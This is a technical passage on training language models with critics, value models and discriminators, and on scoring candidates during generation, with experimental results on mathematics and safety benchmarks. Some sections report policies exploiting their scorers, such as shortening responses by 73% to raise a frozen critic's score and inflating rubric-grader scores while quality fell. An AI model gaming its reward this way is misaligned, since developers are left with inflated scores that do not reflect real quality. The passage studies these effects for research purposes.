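PPO with an ordinary critic had worked for InstructGPT, whose responses were fairly short. It broke down when developers began training models to reason at length. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Under standard PPO settings, the model's responses soon became much shorter, and it solved only 5.6% of the problems.

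Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to two practices carried over from earlier work. One was to start the critic as a copy of the reward model. Because a reward model is trained only on finished responses, it tends to score unfinished ones low, and its predictions rise as the text gets longer even if the reasoning is making no progress. Almost every residual is then positive. The earliest tokens accumulate the most residuals and get the largest advantages, which pushed the policy towards short responses.

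The other habit was to set λ to 0.95, a common choice in video games and robot simulations, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. When the only reward comes at the end, its weight for a token 100 steps earlier is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.006. The critic's training targets used the same λ, so over most of a long response the critic learned from its own earlier predictions.

The repaired method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic alone on responses from a fixed policy, using the rewards they actually received. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, this raised the AIME score to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. The length of the pretraining mattered. A hundred steps of RL after 50, 100 and 150 steps of critic pretraining gave scores of 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%. The policy's own λ worked best just below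 1:

| λ for the policy | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

A fixed λ still treats short and long responses differently. *VAPO* (2025), from the same company, ByteDance, makes it depend on the response length *l*:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, l}$$

With VAPO's α of 0.05, λ is 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The weights fade over about a twentieth of the response, whatever its length. The final reward's direct weight for the first token is still only about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or two parts in a billion, so early tokens depend on the critic's value estimates for their signal.

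The full VAPO recipe scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for standard PPO. It scored 11 without critic pretraining, 33 without the separate λ, and 45 without the length adjustment. DAPO, the best critic-free method in the comparison, scored 50. Part of VAPO's lead over DAPO comes from an SFT-style loss on the correct responses it samples, and without that loss VAPO scored 54.

It is less clear how much critic pretraining matters elsewhere. *Li²SAO* (2026) reports that SAO also found it essential. But *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the instability to the policy updates. With 2 to 16 updates on each batch of responses, the policy either became nearly deterministic or grew steadily more random, while training with a single update per batch was stable for hundreds of steps. However, the critic was trained for 30 steps before policy training began,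 so the result doesn't show that an untrained critic is harmless.

#### Best Practice Critic Optimization

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (BPCO), Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) make the most systematic attempt to separate these causes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach almost 100% on these problems, so failure points to the training rather than the model's ability. They changed the standard recipe one step at a time, usually keeping the earlier changes, and used AIME 2025 to check whether the model was merely fitting the training problems.

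The first change was to replace PPO's policy update with a variant called DPPO. PPO usually limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so a token with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. DPPO limits the change in probability itself, by the same amount for every token. With λ = 1, PPO's training reward rose and then collapsed, while DPPO's stayed stable. Lowering λ to 0.99 made DPPO unstable, because errors in the critic could now bias the advantages. Qi and colleagues kept this setting as a stress test for the next changes.

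The next problem was that the critic predicted impossible values. The rewards were 0 or 1, so no prefix can have a value outside that range, but the usual output layer can produce any number. BPCO passes the raw output *z* through a curve that stays between the lowest and highest possible rewards:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right)$$

With this bound the training reward approached 1, even at λ = 0.99.

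Training the critic directly on final rewards, as VC-PPO does, made learning faster and steadier. The test also showed that explained variance, the share of the variation in the targets that the critic's predictions account for, can be misleading. Developers often monitor it, but with λ = 0.99 in the critic's targets, it quickly approached 100% while the policy's training was still unstable. Those targets included the critic's own earlier predictions, so fitting them well didn't show that the critic could predict rewards.

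The fourth change was to stop rescaling advantages. Many PPO programs subtract the batch average from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation. Once the policy solves nearly every problem, this magnifies noise, much as GRPO's division does. Without rescaling, the model did about as well on the training problems and better on AIME.

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can also use information that the policy must not have. When the critic received the reference answer to each problem, its predictions improved and the policy learned faster. But the AIME score peaked earlier and then fell, a sign of overfitting on such a small set.

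The last test compared settings of the policy's λ. With λ fixed at 0.99, the policy fitted the training problems fastest, but its AIME score later declined. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. VAPO's length-dependent formula with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise. At that setting, the final reward keeps about 8% of its weight even for the first token, far more than with the α used in VAPO.

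Qi and colleagues also compared BPCO on larger tasks with a group-based method that sampled 16 responses per prompt, using the same total number of responses for both. BPCO did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 problems. With two 30-billion-parameter models, it did better on one and equally well on the other. The reference answer was more useful on these larger tasks, where overfitting was less likely. The comparison excludes the extra computation and memory that the critic needs.

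### When a critic pays off

The bias-variance tradeoff suggests that the choice between a critic and a group average should depend on how many responses go into each update. A larger batch averages out the noise in GRPO's estimates but does not remove the bias from a faulty critic.

Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same rule for updating the policy and differed in how they estimated advantages. The critic-based runs used VAPO's formula with three values of α. A low α relies heavily on the critic's intermediate predictions, while a high one gives more weight to the final reward. The mathematics runs trained a 3-billion-parameter model, and the terminal runs trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to carry out tasks by typing commands. The scores are average percentages on separate test sets:

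| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | Critic, α = 0.1 | Critic, α = 0.5 | Critic, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
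| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not run | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not run | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not run | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, GRPO needed 1,024 responses per update to outperform the version that relied most on the critic. It needed 1,024 to match the version with α = 0.5 and 256 to match the one with α = 1.5, counting differences within two standard errors as ties. In the terminal tasks, it was clearly behind at 128 and 512 and caught up only at 2,048. The terminal results come from a single training run per setting, so their exact order is uncertain.

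To explain the pattern, Wei and colleagues compared the direction of each method's update with that of the true policy gradient. For a batch of *B* responses, the expected cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions match perfectly, is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu / B}}$$

Here *c* is the similarity that an unlimited batch would reach, and ν measures the noise. Bias lowers *c*. Suppose a critic-based method has *c* = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has *c* = 1 and ν = 400. With 100 responses, the critic-based method reaches a similarity of 0.57 and GRPO reaches 0.45. With 1,000 responses, the critic-based method reaches 0.76 and GRPO reaches 0.85. The two methods are equal at about 430 responses.

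Wei and colleagues checked the formula on simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million trials. Its predictions closely matched the measured similarities. Longer tasks also moved the crossover to larger batch sizes. In a pendulum simulation with α = 0.1, GRPO took the lead at a batch size of 4 when an episode lasted 5 steps, 256 when it lasted 25, and 65,536 when it lasted 200. Wei and colleagues did not measure *c* and ν in language models, so the evidence for the explanation there is that the scores follow a similar pattern.

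In the terminal tasks from the same experiments, a critic-based run with 128 responses per update did about as well as GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Pretraining the critic took about 50 more GPU-hours, but later runs could reuse it. With 2,048 responses per update, GRPO reached the same score with 18% to 29% less computation. A critic therefore makes most sense when responses take a lot of computation to generate and batches are small.

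Token-by-token credit may not be the main source of the benefit. In the control tasks, a critic used only as a baseline, with λ = 1, did almost exactly as well as one with α = 1.5.

### Flat predictions

A critic can also predict outcomes well across responses without detecting where a particular response went wrong. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this value flattening. They took 64 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, cut each at 19 points and had the policy finish every prefix between 128 and 256 times. The success rate often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next, but the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. If predictions stay flat, GAE gives every token in a response nearly the same advantage, much like GRPO, which has no critic.

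Ironically, one cause is the use of final rewards as targets, which VC-PPO and BPCO adopted to remove bias. All positions in a response then share one target, *R*. Writing $v_t$ for the predictions and $\bar v$ for their average, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The second part is the variance of the predictions within the response. For the earlier values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 with a final reward of 1, the loss is 0.26, of which 0.04 is variance. Predicting 0.53 at every position would remove that 0.04, even if the original changes in value were correct. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible critic, the true values would still minimise the average loss, since different responses pass through similar prefixes and end differently, but real training falls short of these conditions. Neighbouring prefixes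 also differ by only one token and produce nearly identical updates, which pulls their predictions together.

Li, Yan and colleagues therefore trained the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and added a fourth near the end of long responses. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO scored 39.3% with the smaller model and 47.9% with the larger. Three randomly placed points gave only 36.6% with the smaller model, so training on fewer points is not enough by itself. The larger model gained much less than the smaller one, and it is unclear how much of the gain would remain in the largest models.

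### A frozen critic as the only reward

At the last token of a response, a critic is in effect a reward model trained on the policy's own output. *Unlocking the Critic* tests whether the critic can replace the original reward. Li, Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and its critic on mathematics, with an answer checker providing the reward. They then froze the critic and continued training an earlier copy of the policy for 300 steps, with the critic as the only source of reward.

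The policy quickly exploited the critic's raw score. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic scored longer ones lower, and within 100 steps the policy had shortened its responses by 73%. With the critic's score corrected for length, the policy reached 29.2% on AIME 2026, above the 25.0% peak of a run that used the answer checker, but every run of this kind later declined. Training became stable only with a yes-or-no reward based on whether the corrected score passed a threshold, so that raising the score further earned no extra reward.

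With that reward, the policy averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for continued training with the answer checker. Both runs started from 40.0%, and such small gains make it hard to tell the two rewards apart. The critic had already been trained on about 560,000 checked answers, so the experiment removed the checker only from the last stage, where each step then took 28% less time.

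The study also measured how early a critic can tell correct attempts from incorrect ones. After 256 tokens, the critic predicted success very well across problems, mostly because it could distinguish hard problems from easy ones. When it compared a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem, its accuracy was close to chance. After 1,024 tokens it scored the correct attempt higher 60% of the time, and after 4,096 tokens 84%. When the researchers stopped responses at 1,024 tokens and rewarded the policy with the critic's raw prediction, the share of training problems the policy solved rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its score on the validation problems fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

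### Preference and safety rewards

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. In the test closest to a preference reward, Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts, with another language model grading its responses against rubrics. BPCO learned faster than the group-based method, which eventually caught up. Giving the critic the rubric improved its predictions but not the policy. The test measured only the grader's score, and in rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, such a score kept rising after quality had begun to fall. None of the experiments in this section used a reward for safety or a reward model trained on human preferences.

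Some of the repairs would need changes for learned rewards. Bounding the critic's predictions requires a reward with a known range, such as a classifier's probability that a response is aligned, whereas a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed limits. Yuan and colleagues also left out the KL penalty, arguing that a policy cannot exploit a rule-based check in the way it can exploit a learned reward. With a token-by-token penalty, the critic must also predict future penalties, and its targets are no longer identical across a response. The problems of very long responses should matter less for ordinary conversational replies. In a 50-token reply, the final reward keeps about 8% of its weight at the first token even with λ = 0.95.

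Improving the critic does not correct errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates long answers, an accurate critic will assign high values to prefixes that lead to them, and the policy may learn to write long answers sooner.

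## Scoring candidates during generation, with the weights unchanged

A learned scorer can also improve a model's text without further training the policy. The program running the model generates several candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones. Reward models are suited to scoring whole responses, and value models to scoring single tokens or short blocks of text.

### Best-of-N

In best-of-*N* sampling, the model writes *N* responses to the same prompt and the program returns the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose each response has a 0.3 chance of being aligned, independently of the others. The probability that four responses are all unaligned is 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so at least one is aligned 76% of the time. With eight responses, this rises to 94%.

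Those figures assume a scorer that always recognises an aligned response. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a fallible yes-or-no check, which accepts a good response with probability τ and a bad one with probability *f*. The program returns a random accepted response, or nothing if the check rejects them all. If *p* is the chance that a response is good, the check accepts a given sample with probability *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*), and an accepted sample is good with probability τ*p*/*s*. The chance of returning a good response is therefore

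$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\,\big(1 - (1-s)^N\big)$$

With τ = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, the 76% falls to 58%. Eight samples give 65%, and taking more can't raise it above 66%. This limit is more serious when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) estimated that the best number of samples for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, was three or fewer, even if computation were free.

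Picking the highest-scoring response can be worse than picking at random among accepted responses, because it selects for the scorer's largest errors. Suppose 30% of responses are aligned, and 1% are unaligned but score highest. Best-of-*N* then succeeds only if the sample contains an aligned response and none of the top-scoring unaligned ones, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.69ᴺ. This is 73% for *N* = 4, peaks at 88% for *N* = 10 and falls to 37% for *N* = 100.

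Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that this pattern is general. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they showed that best-of-*N* falls short of a good comparison policy by at most *C*/*N* + ε√*N*. *C* is larger when the model rarely writes the responses the comparison policy favours, and ε is the reward model's typical error. Drawing more samples shrinks the first term but enlarges the second.

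Inference-time pessimism accepts or rejects responses at random, with a probability of acceptance that rises linearly once the score passes a cutoff. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this can make a response at most about ten times as probable as it was under the model alone. The exponential weights of KL-regularised RL could multiply its probability by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Tests on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, used the small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples per problem. With a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while pessimism left it about unchanged. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism raised it by 12.4%, so pessimism mattered mainly when the reward model was weak.

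Best-of-N is also inefficient, because it doesn't use high-scoring samples to improve later ones. In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the model's internal state just before it computes token probabilities. They score the resulting responses, shift the noise towards the patterns that scored well, and sample again. This reached higher rewards than best-of-N with the same number of samples, but the responses are only better if the reward model is right.

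### Guiding each token with a value model

Value-guided decoding scores text as the language model generates it. At each step, the program takes the most probable next tokens, often about ten, and uses a value model to score the prefix each would create. It multiplies each token's probability by exp(value/β), rescales the results to sum to one, and samples the next token from them.

Suppose the model's answer to the question about the neighbour's flat starts with "Ask" with probability 0.3 and "Go" with probability 0.7. The value model predicts that 90% of responses starting with "Ask" will be aligned, and 20% of those starting with "Go". At β = 0.5, the weights are 0.3 × e^1.8 = 1.81 and 0.7 × e^0.4 = 1.04, so the probability of "Ask" rises to 63%.

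This procedure aims at the same optimum as KL-regularised RL, which gives each whole response a probability of π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)/*Z*. Adding up the probabilities of all the responses that continue a prefix *s* with a token *a* gives the optimal next-token probabilities:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{\exp(V_\beta(s,a)/\beta)}{\exp(V_\beta(s)/\beta)}, \qquad V_\beta(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r/\beta) \mid s\big]$$

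When we multiply these probabilities across a response, each numerator cancels the next denominator. This leaves only exp(*r*/β) from the last token and *Z* from the first, which gives the formula for the whole response. With perfect values, guided decoding would therefore sample from the policy that RL approximates.

The value in this formula, called the soft value, gives more weight to rare, very good outcomes than the expected reward that an ordinary critic predicts, because guidance at later tokens can make those outcomes common. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two branches. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1, while the right gives 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. If both branches start out equally likely and β is 0.1, a model guided by expected reward goes left 62% of the time. Guided by soft value, it goes right 99.8% of the time, and then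 almost always gets the reward of 1.

When the reward is 0 or 1, an ordinary critic is still enough to compute the exact weight. If *V* is the predicted chance of an aligned response, the weight is 1 + *V*(e^(1/β) − 1). In the earlier example, this gives "Ask" a probability of 56% instead of 63%.

The value model predicts the outcome when the unguided model finishes the text, so its target stays fixed, unlike a PPO critic's. But guidance leads to prefixes that the unguided model rarely writes, and the value model's predictions may be poor there. Zhou and colleagues therefore had the guided model start responses and the unguided model finish them, then trained the value model on the outcomes. A second round of this raised validation accuracy on GSM8K from 82.3% to 83.5%.

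On the GSM8K test set, a 1-billion-parameter value model raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 69.1% to 78.4%. Guidance by expected reward reached 77.8% but moved more than twice as far from the original model, with a KL divergence of 6.39 instead of 2.65. Best-of-8 reached 85.9% with the same value model as the scorer, but it needed eight responses per question. Taking the most common of eight answers gave 85.8%, but that works only for questions with short answers that a program can compare.

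#### Why whole-response scorers fail on prefixes

A reward model trained on whole responses cannot reliably replace the value model during generation, because it rates a prefix as if the response ended there, and its training data contained few such fragments. For example, "No problem" is a bad complete answer to the question about the flat but can begin a good one. The length bias that Yuan and colleagues found adds an error unrelated to content.

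Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, tested guided generation on 100 general instructions, using Qwen3-1.7B before any post-training. Without guidance, the responses averaged 1.81 when scored by a separate reward model. Guiding every token with a whole-response reward model, following an earlier method called ARGS, lowered the average to −9.57. Using a value model trained on the final reward at every position instead gave an average of 3.13, higher than without guidance.

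Another value model raised it to 5.53. Its training required only the average prediction over a response to match the reward, which avoids the flat predictions that Li, Yan and colleagues described. When Hu and colleagues inserted a nonsense phrase halfway through a response, this model's scores dropped much more sharply. However, many sets of token scores have the same average, so the loss does not force each score to equal the expected reward of its prefix, and the link to the RL optimum is only approximate.

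Scoring every candidate token is slow. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) also describes a search over blocks of tokens. The program keeps *B* partial responses, samples *B* continuations of each and retains the *B* with the highest values.

### DExperts: guidance from two language models

DExperts, which Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the value model with two small language models. Developers fine-tune one, the expert, on aligned text and the other, the anti-expert, on unaligned text. During generation, the program adds the difference between their outputs to the output of the main model:

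$$\tilde{z} = z + \gamma\,(z^+ - z^-), \qquad \tilde\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s) \left(\frac{\pi^+(a \mid s)}{\pi^-(a \mid s)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

*z* stands for the raw token scores that a network converts into probabilities. The plus and minus signs mark the expert and the anti-expert, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the expert gives "Ask" and "Go" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the anti-expert gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With γ = 1, the main model's probability for "Ask" triples from 0.3 to 0.9, and its probability for "Go" halves from 0.7 to 0.35. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, "Ask" has a probability of 72%.

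DExperts can use unaligned responses in supervised fine-tuning because its formula subtracts the output of the model trained to imitate them. The method is closely related to a value model. If the two small models matched their data perfectly, then by Bayes' rule the ratio of the probabilities they assign to a token would equal the factor by which that token changes the odds that the whole text is aligned. *Second Thoughts are Best* later used DExperts as a baseline for trained refinement.

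### Filtering out unsafe tokens

DExperts and exponential weighting adjust probabilities at every token, even when the response would have been fine anyway. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) removes only the tokens whose value is below a threshold and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 removes "Go", while a threshold of 0.1 leaves both tokens with their original probabilities.

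Einbinder and colleagues trained a value model, a small network that reads the main model's internal state, to predict the chance of a safe response. They used 5,000 prompts with 16 to 24 sampled responses each, and Llama-3.1-8B labelled each response safe or unsafe. During generation, the program samples one token from the main model and accepts it if the predicted chance is above a threshold. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more candidates and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest predicted chance if none does.

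To set the threshold, they ran the value model over held-out safe responses and recorded the lowest value in each. They then chose the highest threshold that would interrupt at most a fraction α of these responses, with a small correction for sample size. This limit holds on average for new prompts that resemble the held-out ones, even if the value model is inaccurate. However, a poor value model requires a lower threshold, which stops fewer unsafe responses.

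On HH-RLHF prompts, where 84% of the unfiltered model's responses were harmless, the results were as follows:

| Limit α on interrupted safe responses | Responses unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 83% | 50% | 69 |
| 0.25 | 64% | 90% | 48% | 65 |
| 0.45 | 44% | 94% | 45% | 62 |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96% | 43% | 57 |
| 0.85 | 13% | 96% | 42% | 45 |

The strictest limit on interruptions did not measurably improve safety, and real gains required changing more than a third of all responses. The drop in helpfulness is less worrying than it looks, because the judge counted compliance with harmful requests as helpful and moral refusals as unhelpful. The safety gains may be somewhat overstated, because the same model labelled the training data and judged the results. That model agreed with human labels on 91% of a balanced sample of 280 responses.

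The filter could never lower the expected safety of a response if the value model were perfect, but it can when the value model is learned. The published examples include safe replies that became unsafe after the filter replaced a token.

Exponential weighting changed every response. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, it raised the share of harmless responses from 76% to 80%, while the filter reached 94%. This comparison favours the filter because the weighting was set to the weakest of the five strengths that Einbinder and colleagues tried elsewhere.

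### Steering at only a few tokens

Hu and colleagues also intervened less often, but chose where to intervene by the language model's uncertainty. Their method, sparse inference-time alignment (SIA), calculates the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when several tokens are about equally likely. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the value model reweights the ten most probable tokens. Otherwise the language model continues unguided. The best threshold was usually around 1.0, the entropy of an even choice among about 2.7 tokens.

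Quality usually peaked when the value model intervened at 20% to 80% of tokens, and intervening at more sometimes made the text worse. Choosing positions by entropy worked better than choosing them at random, by attention patterns or from the start of the response. On harmful requests, most of the high-entropy positions came early, so steering only the first tokens did nearly as well when interventions were few.

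Steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 in most settings. With ten candidates per steered token and a value model as large as the main model, steering adds on average about two value-model passes per token to the main model's single pass. Best-of-8 needs eight main-model passes per token before any scoring.

### Compared with training the policy

Training uses a large amount of compute once, while refinement during generation adds compute to every response. The typical training run described earlier samples about 154,000 responses. Best-of-8 writes seven extra responses per prompt, so it exceeds that number after about 22,000 user prompts. Even if scoring and weight updates quadrupled the training run's compute, best-of-8 would exceed it before 90,000 prompts. Generation-time refinement therefore suits experiments and small deployments, while a busy service would soon save money by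 training.

Value guidance can take much less computation per response, but it requires training a value model and keeping it in memory. In Hu and colleagues' timings on Qwen3-1.7B, combining SIA with best-of-N matched the quality of best-of-N alone and cut sampling time from 59 to 11 seconds, but raised memory use from 4.2 to 8.9 gigabytes. A value model can be much smaller than the model it guides. Zhou and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter value model raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 60.6% to 63.1%.

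On quality, the closest comparison comes from the same experiments by Hu and colleagues. They steered models that had received no post-training and compared them with the developers' own post-trained versions. GPT-4o rated 100 responses per test on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Model | Prompts | Unguided | All tokens steered | SIA | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
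| Qwen3-1.7B | General | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmful | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | General | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

Steering did about as well as post-training for Qwen3 but much worse for Llama. The unguided Llama model often repeated the question or drifted off topic, and a value model can only choose among the tokens the main model proposes. The post-trained versions also had different training data and goals, so the table compares finished systems, not two uses of the same scorer.

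Zhou and colleagues did compare guidance with policy training, but only on one task, far simpler than generating ordinary text: finding a path through a small artificial graph. Pretraining had taught the model to pick the first step at random, which succeeds once in *d* attempts if *d* paths leave the start. Policy-gradient training never beat that rate, and DPO reduced accuracy to zero by making both the correct and the incorrect paths less probable. Guiding generation with a value model brought accuracy close to 100%, perhaps because training a separate network was easier than making the policy unlearn its shortcut.

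Leaving the weights unchanged avoids the forgetting that fine-tuning can cause, and developers can adjust the scorer's influence or replace the scorer without retraining the language model. But anyone who runs the weights without the program that applies the scorer gets the original model, including its unaligned responses. Developers can also combine scoring with fine-tuning. SIA improved models that had already been through post-training, though by less than it improved the base models.

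## Adversarial imitation: learning the score from demonstrations

A discriminator is trained on demonstrations and the policy's own responses, so it doesn't need the responses scored by a person or a program that reward models and value models require. In adversarial imitation, the policy and the discriminator are trained in alternation. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the demonstrations, and RL makes the policy more likely to write responses that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations. The discriminator is then trained on the policy's newer responses, so the score it gives changes as the policy changes.

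The method needs no unaligned responses because it treats everything the policy writes as a negative example, including aligned responses. The discriminator measures how typical a response is of the demonstrations, so a good answer unlike any in the demonstrations will score badly.

### The discriminator's loss

Write ρ(*y*) for the probability of response *y* among the demonstrations for a prompt, and π(*y*) for its probability under the policy. The discriminator outputs a number *D*(*y*) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that *y* is a demonstration. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train it with the standard loss for a classifier:

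$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}\big[\log D(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log(1 - D(y))\big]$$

A single response contributes −ρ log *D* − π log(1 − *D*) to this loss. The derivative with respect to *D* is −ρ/*D* + π/(1 − *D*), which is zero at

$$D^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y) + \pi(y)}$$

Suppose half of the demonstrations for the question about the neighbour's flat are "Ask her first", while the policy gives this answer 10% of the time. The best discriminator scores the answer 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. If "Go ahead" has a probability of 0.02 among the demonstrations and 0.4 under the policy, its score is 0.05. Training on these scores makes the first answer more common and the second rarer. When the policy gives the answer "Ask her first" 30% of the time, the retrained discriminator scores it 0.63, and at 50% the score is 0.5. If the policy overshoots to 80%, the score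 drops to 0.38, so overusing a good answer lowers its reward.

Once the two distributions match, every response scores 0.5, every advantage is zero and the policy gets no further training signal. In practice, a discriminator's scores still vary slightly around 0.5. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify that noise, so Damani and colleagues leave it out.

The formula assumes ρ is known, but a dataset often has only one demonstration per prompt, so the discriminator has to generalise from other prompts. It may learn whatever difference is easiest to detect, such as length.

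### Choosing the reward

The policy's reward can be *D* itself, its logarithm, or the logit, log(*D*/(1 − *D*)). For the best discriminator, they compare as follows:

| ρ | π | *D* | log *D* | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 | −0.18 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.998 | −0.002 | 6.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | −6.22 | −6.21 |

The logarithm of *D* falls without limit for responses that are absent from the demonstrations. The logit does too, and it also rises without limit for demonstrated responses that the policy rarely produces. *D* itself stays between 0 and 1.

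Averaging a reward over the policy's responses shows what training minimises. For the best discriminator, *D*/(1 − *D*) equals ρ/π, so the average logit is

$$\sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\rho(y)}{\pi(y)} = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)$$

Maximising the logit therefore minimises KL(π‖ρ), the KL divergence of the policy from the demonstrations. SFT minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(ρ‖π), which depends only on how probable the policy makes the demonstrated responses. KL(π‖ρ) is large when the policy writes things that the demonstrations lack, so minimising it adds a penalty that is missing from the SFT loss.

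With *D* as the reward, the average is

$$\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)\,\rho(y)}{\rho(y)+\pi(y)} = \frac12 - \frac14 \sum_y \frac{(\rho(y)-\pi(y))^2}{\rho(y)+\pi(y)}$$

The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. When the reward is log *D*, the policy minimises KL(π‖ρ) − KL(π‖*m*), where *m* is the average of ρ and π.

These identities are exact for the average reward. However, each policy update holds the discriminator fixed, and such an update follows the exact gradient of the divergence only when the reward is the logit. When the reward is *D*, a small step instead reduces KL(ρ‖*m*), one of the two terms in the Jensen–Shannon divergence. All these quantities are zero only when the policy matches the demonstrations, so the choice of reward matters mainly for training stability and for policies that cannot match the demonstrations completely.

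### From inverse RL to self-play

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised in 2000, starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour is close to optimal. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, explain that language fits this framework because only the reward is unknown. The effect of each action is known, since the program just appends the chosen token to the text. SFT does without a reward by copying actions directly, as the ALVINN self-driving system did with human drivers in 1988.

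In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) for control tasks such as moving simulated robots. GAIL trains a policy and a discriminator together. TextGAIL applied the idea to pretrained language models in 2021. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues note in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) that TextGAIL also trained the policy directly on the demonstrations. Doing the same with a modern reasoning model would require demonstrations of reasoning, but most datasets contain only answers.

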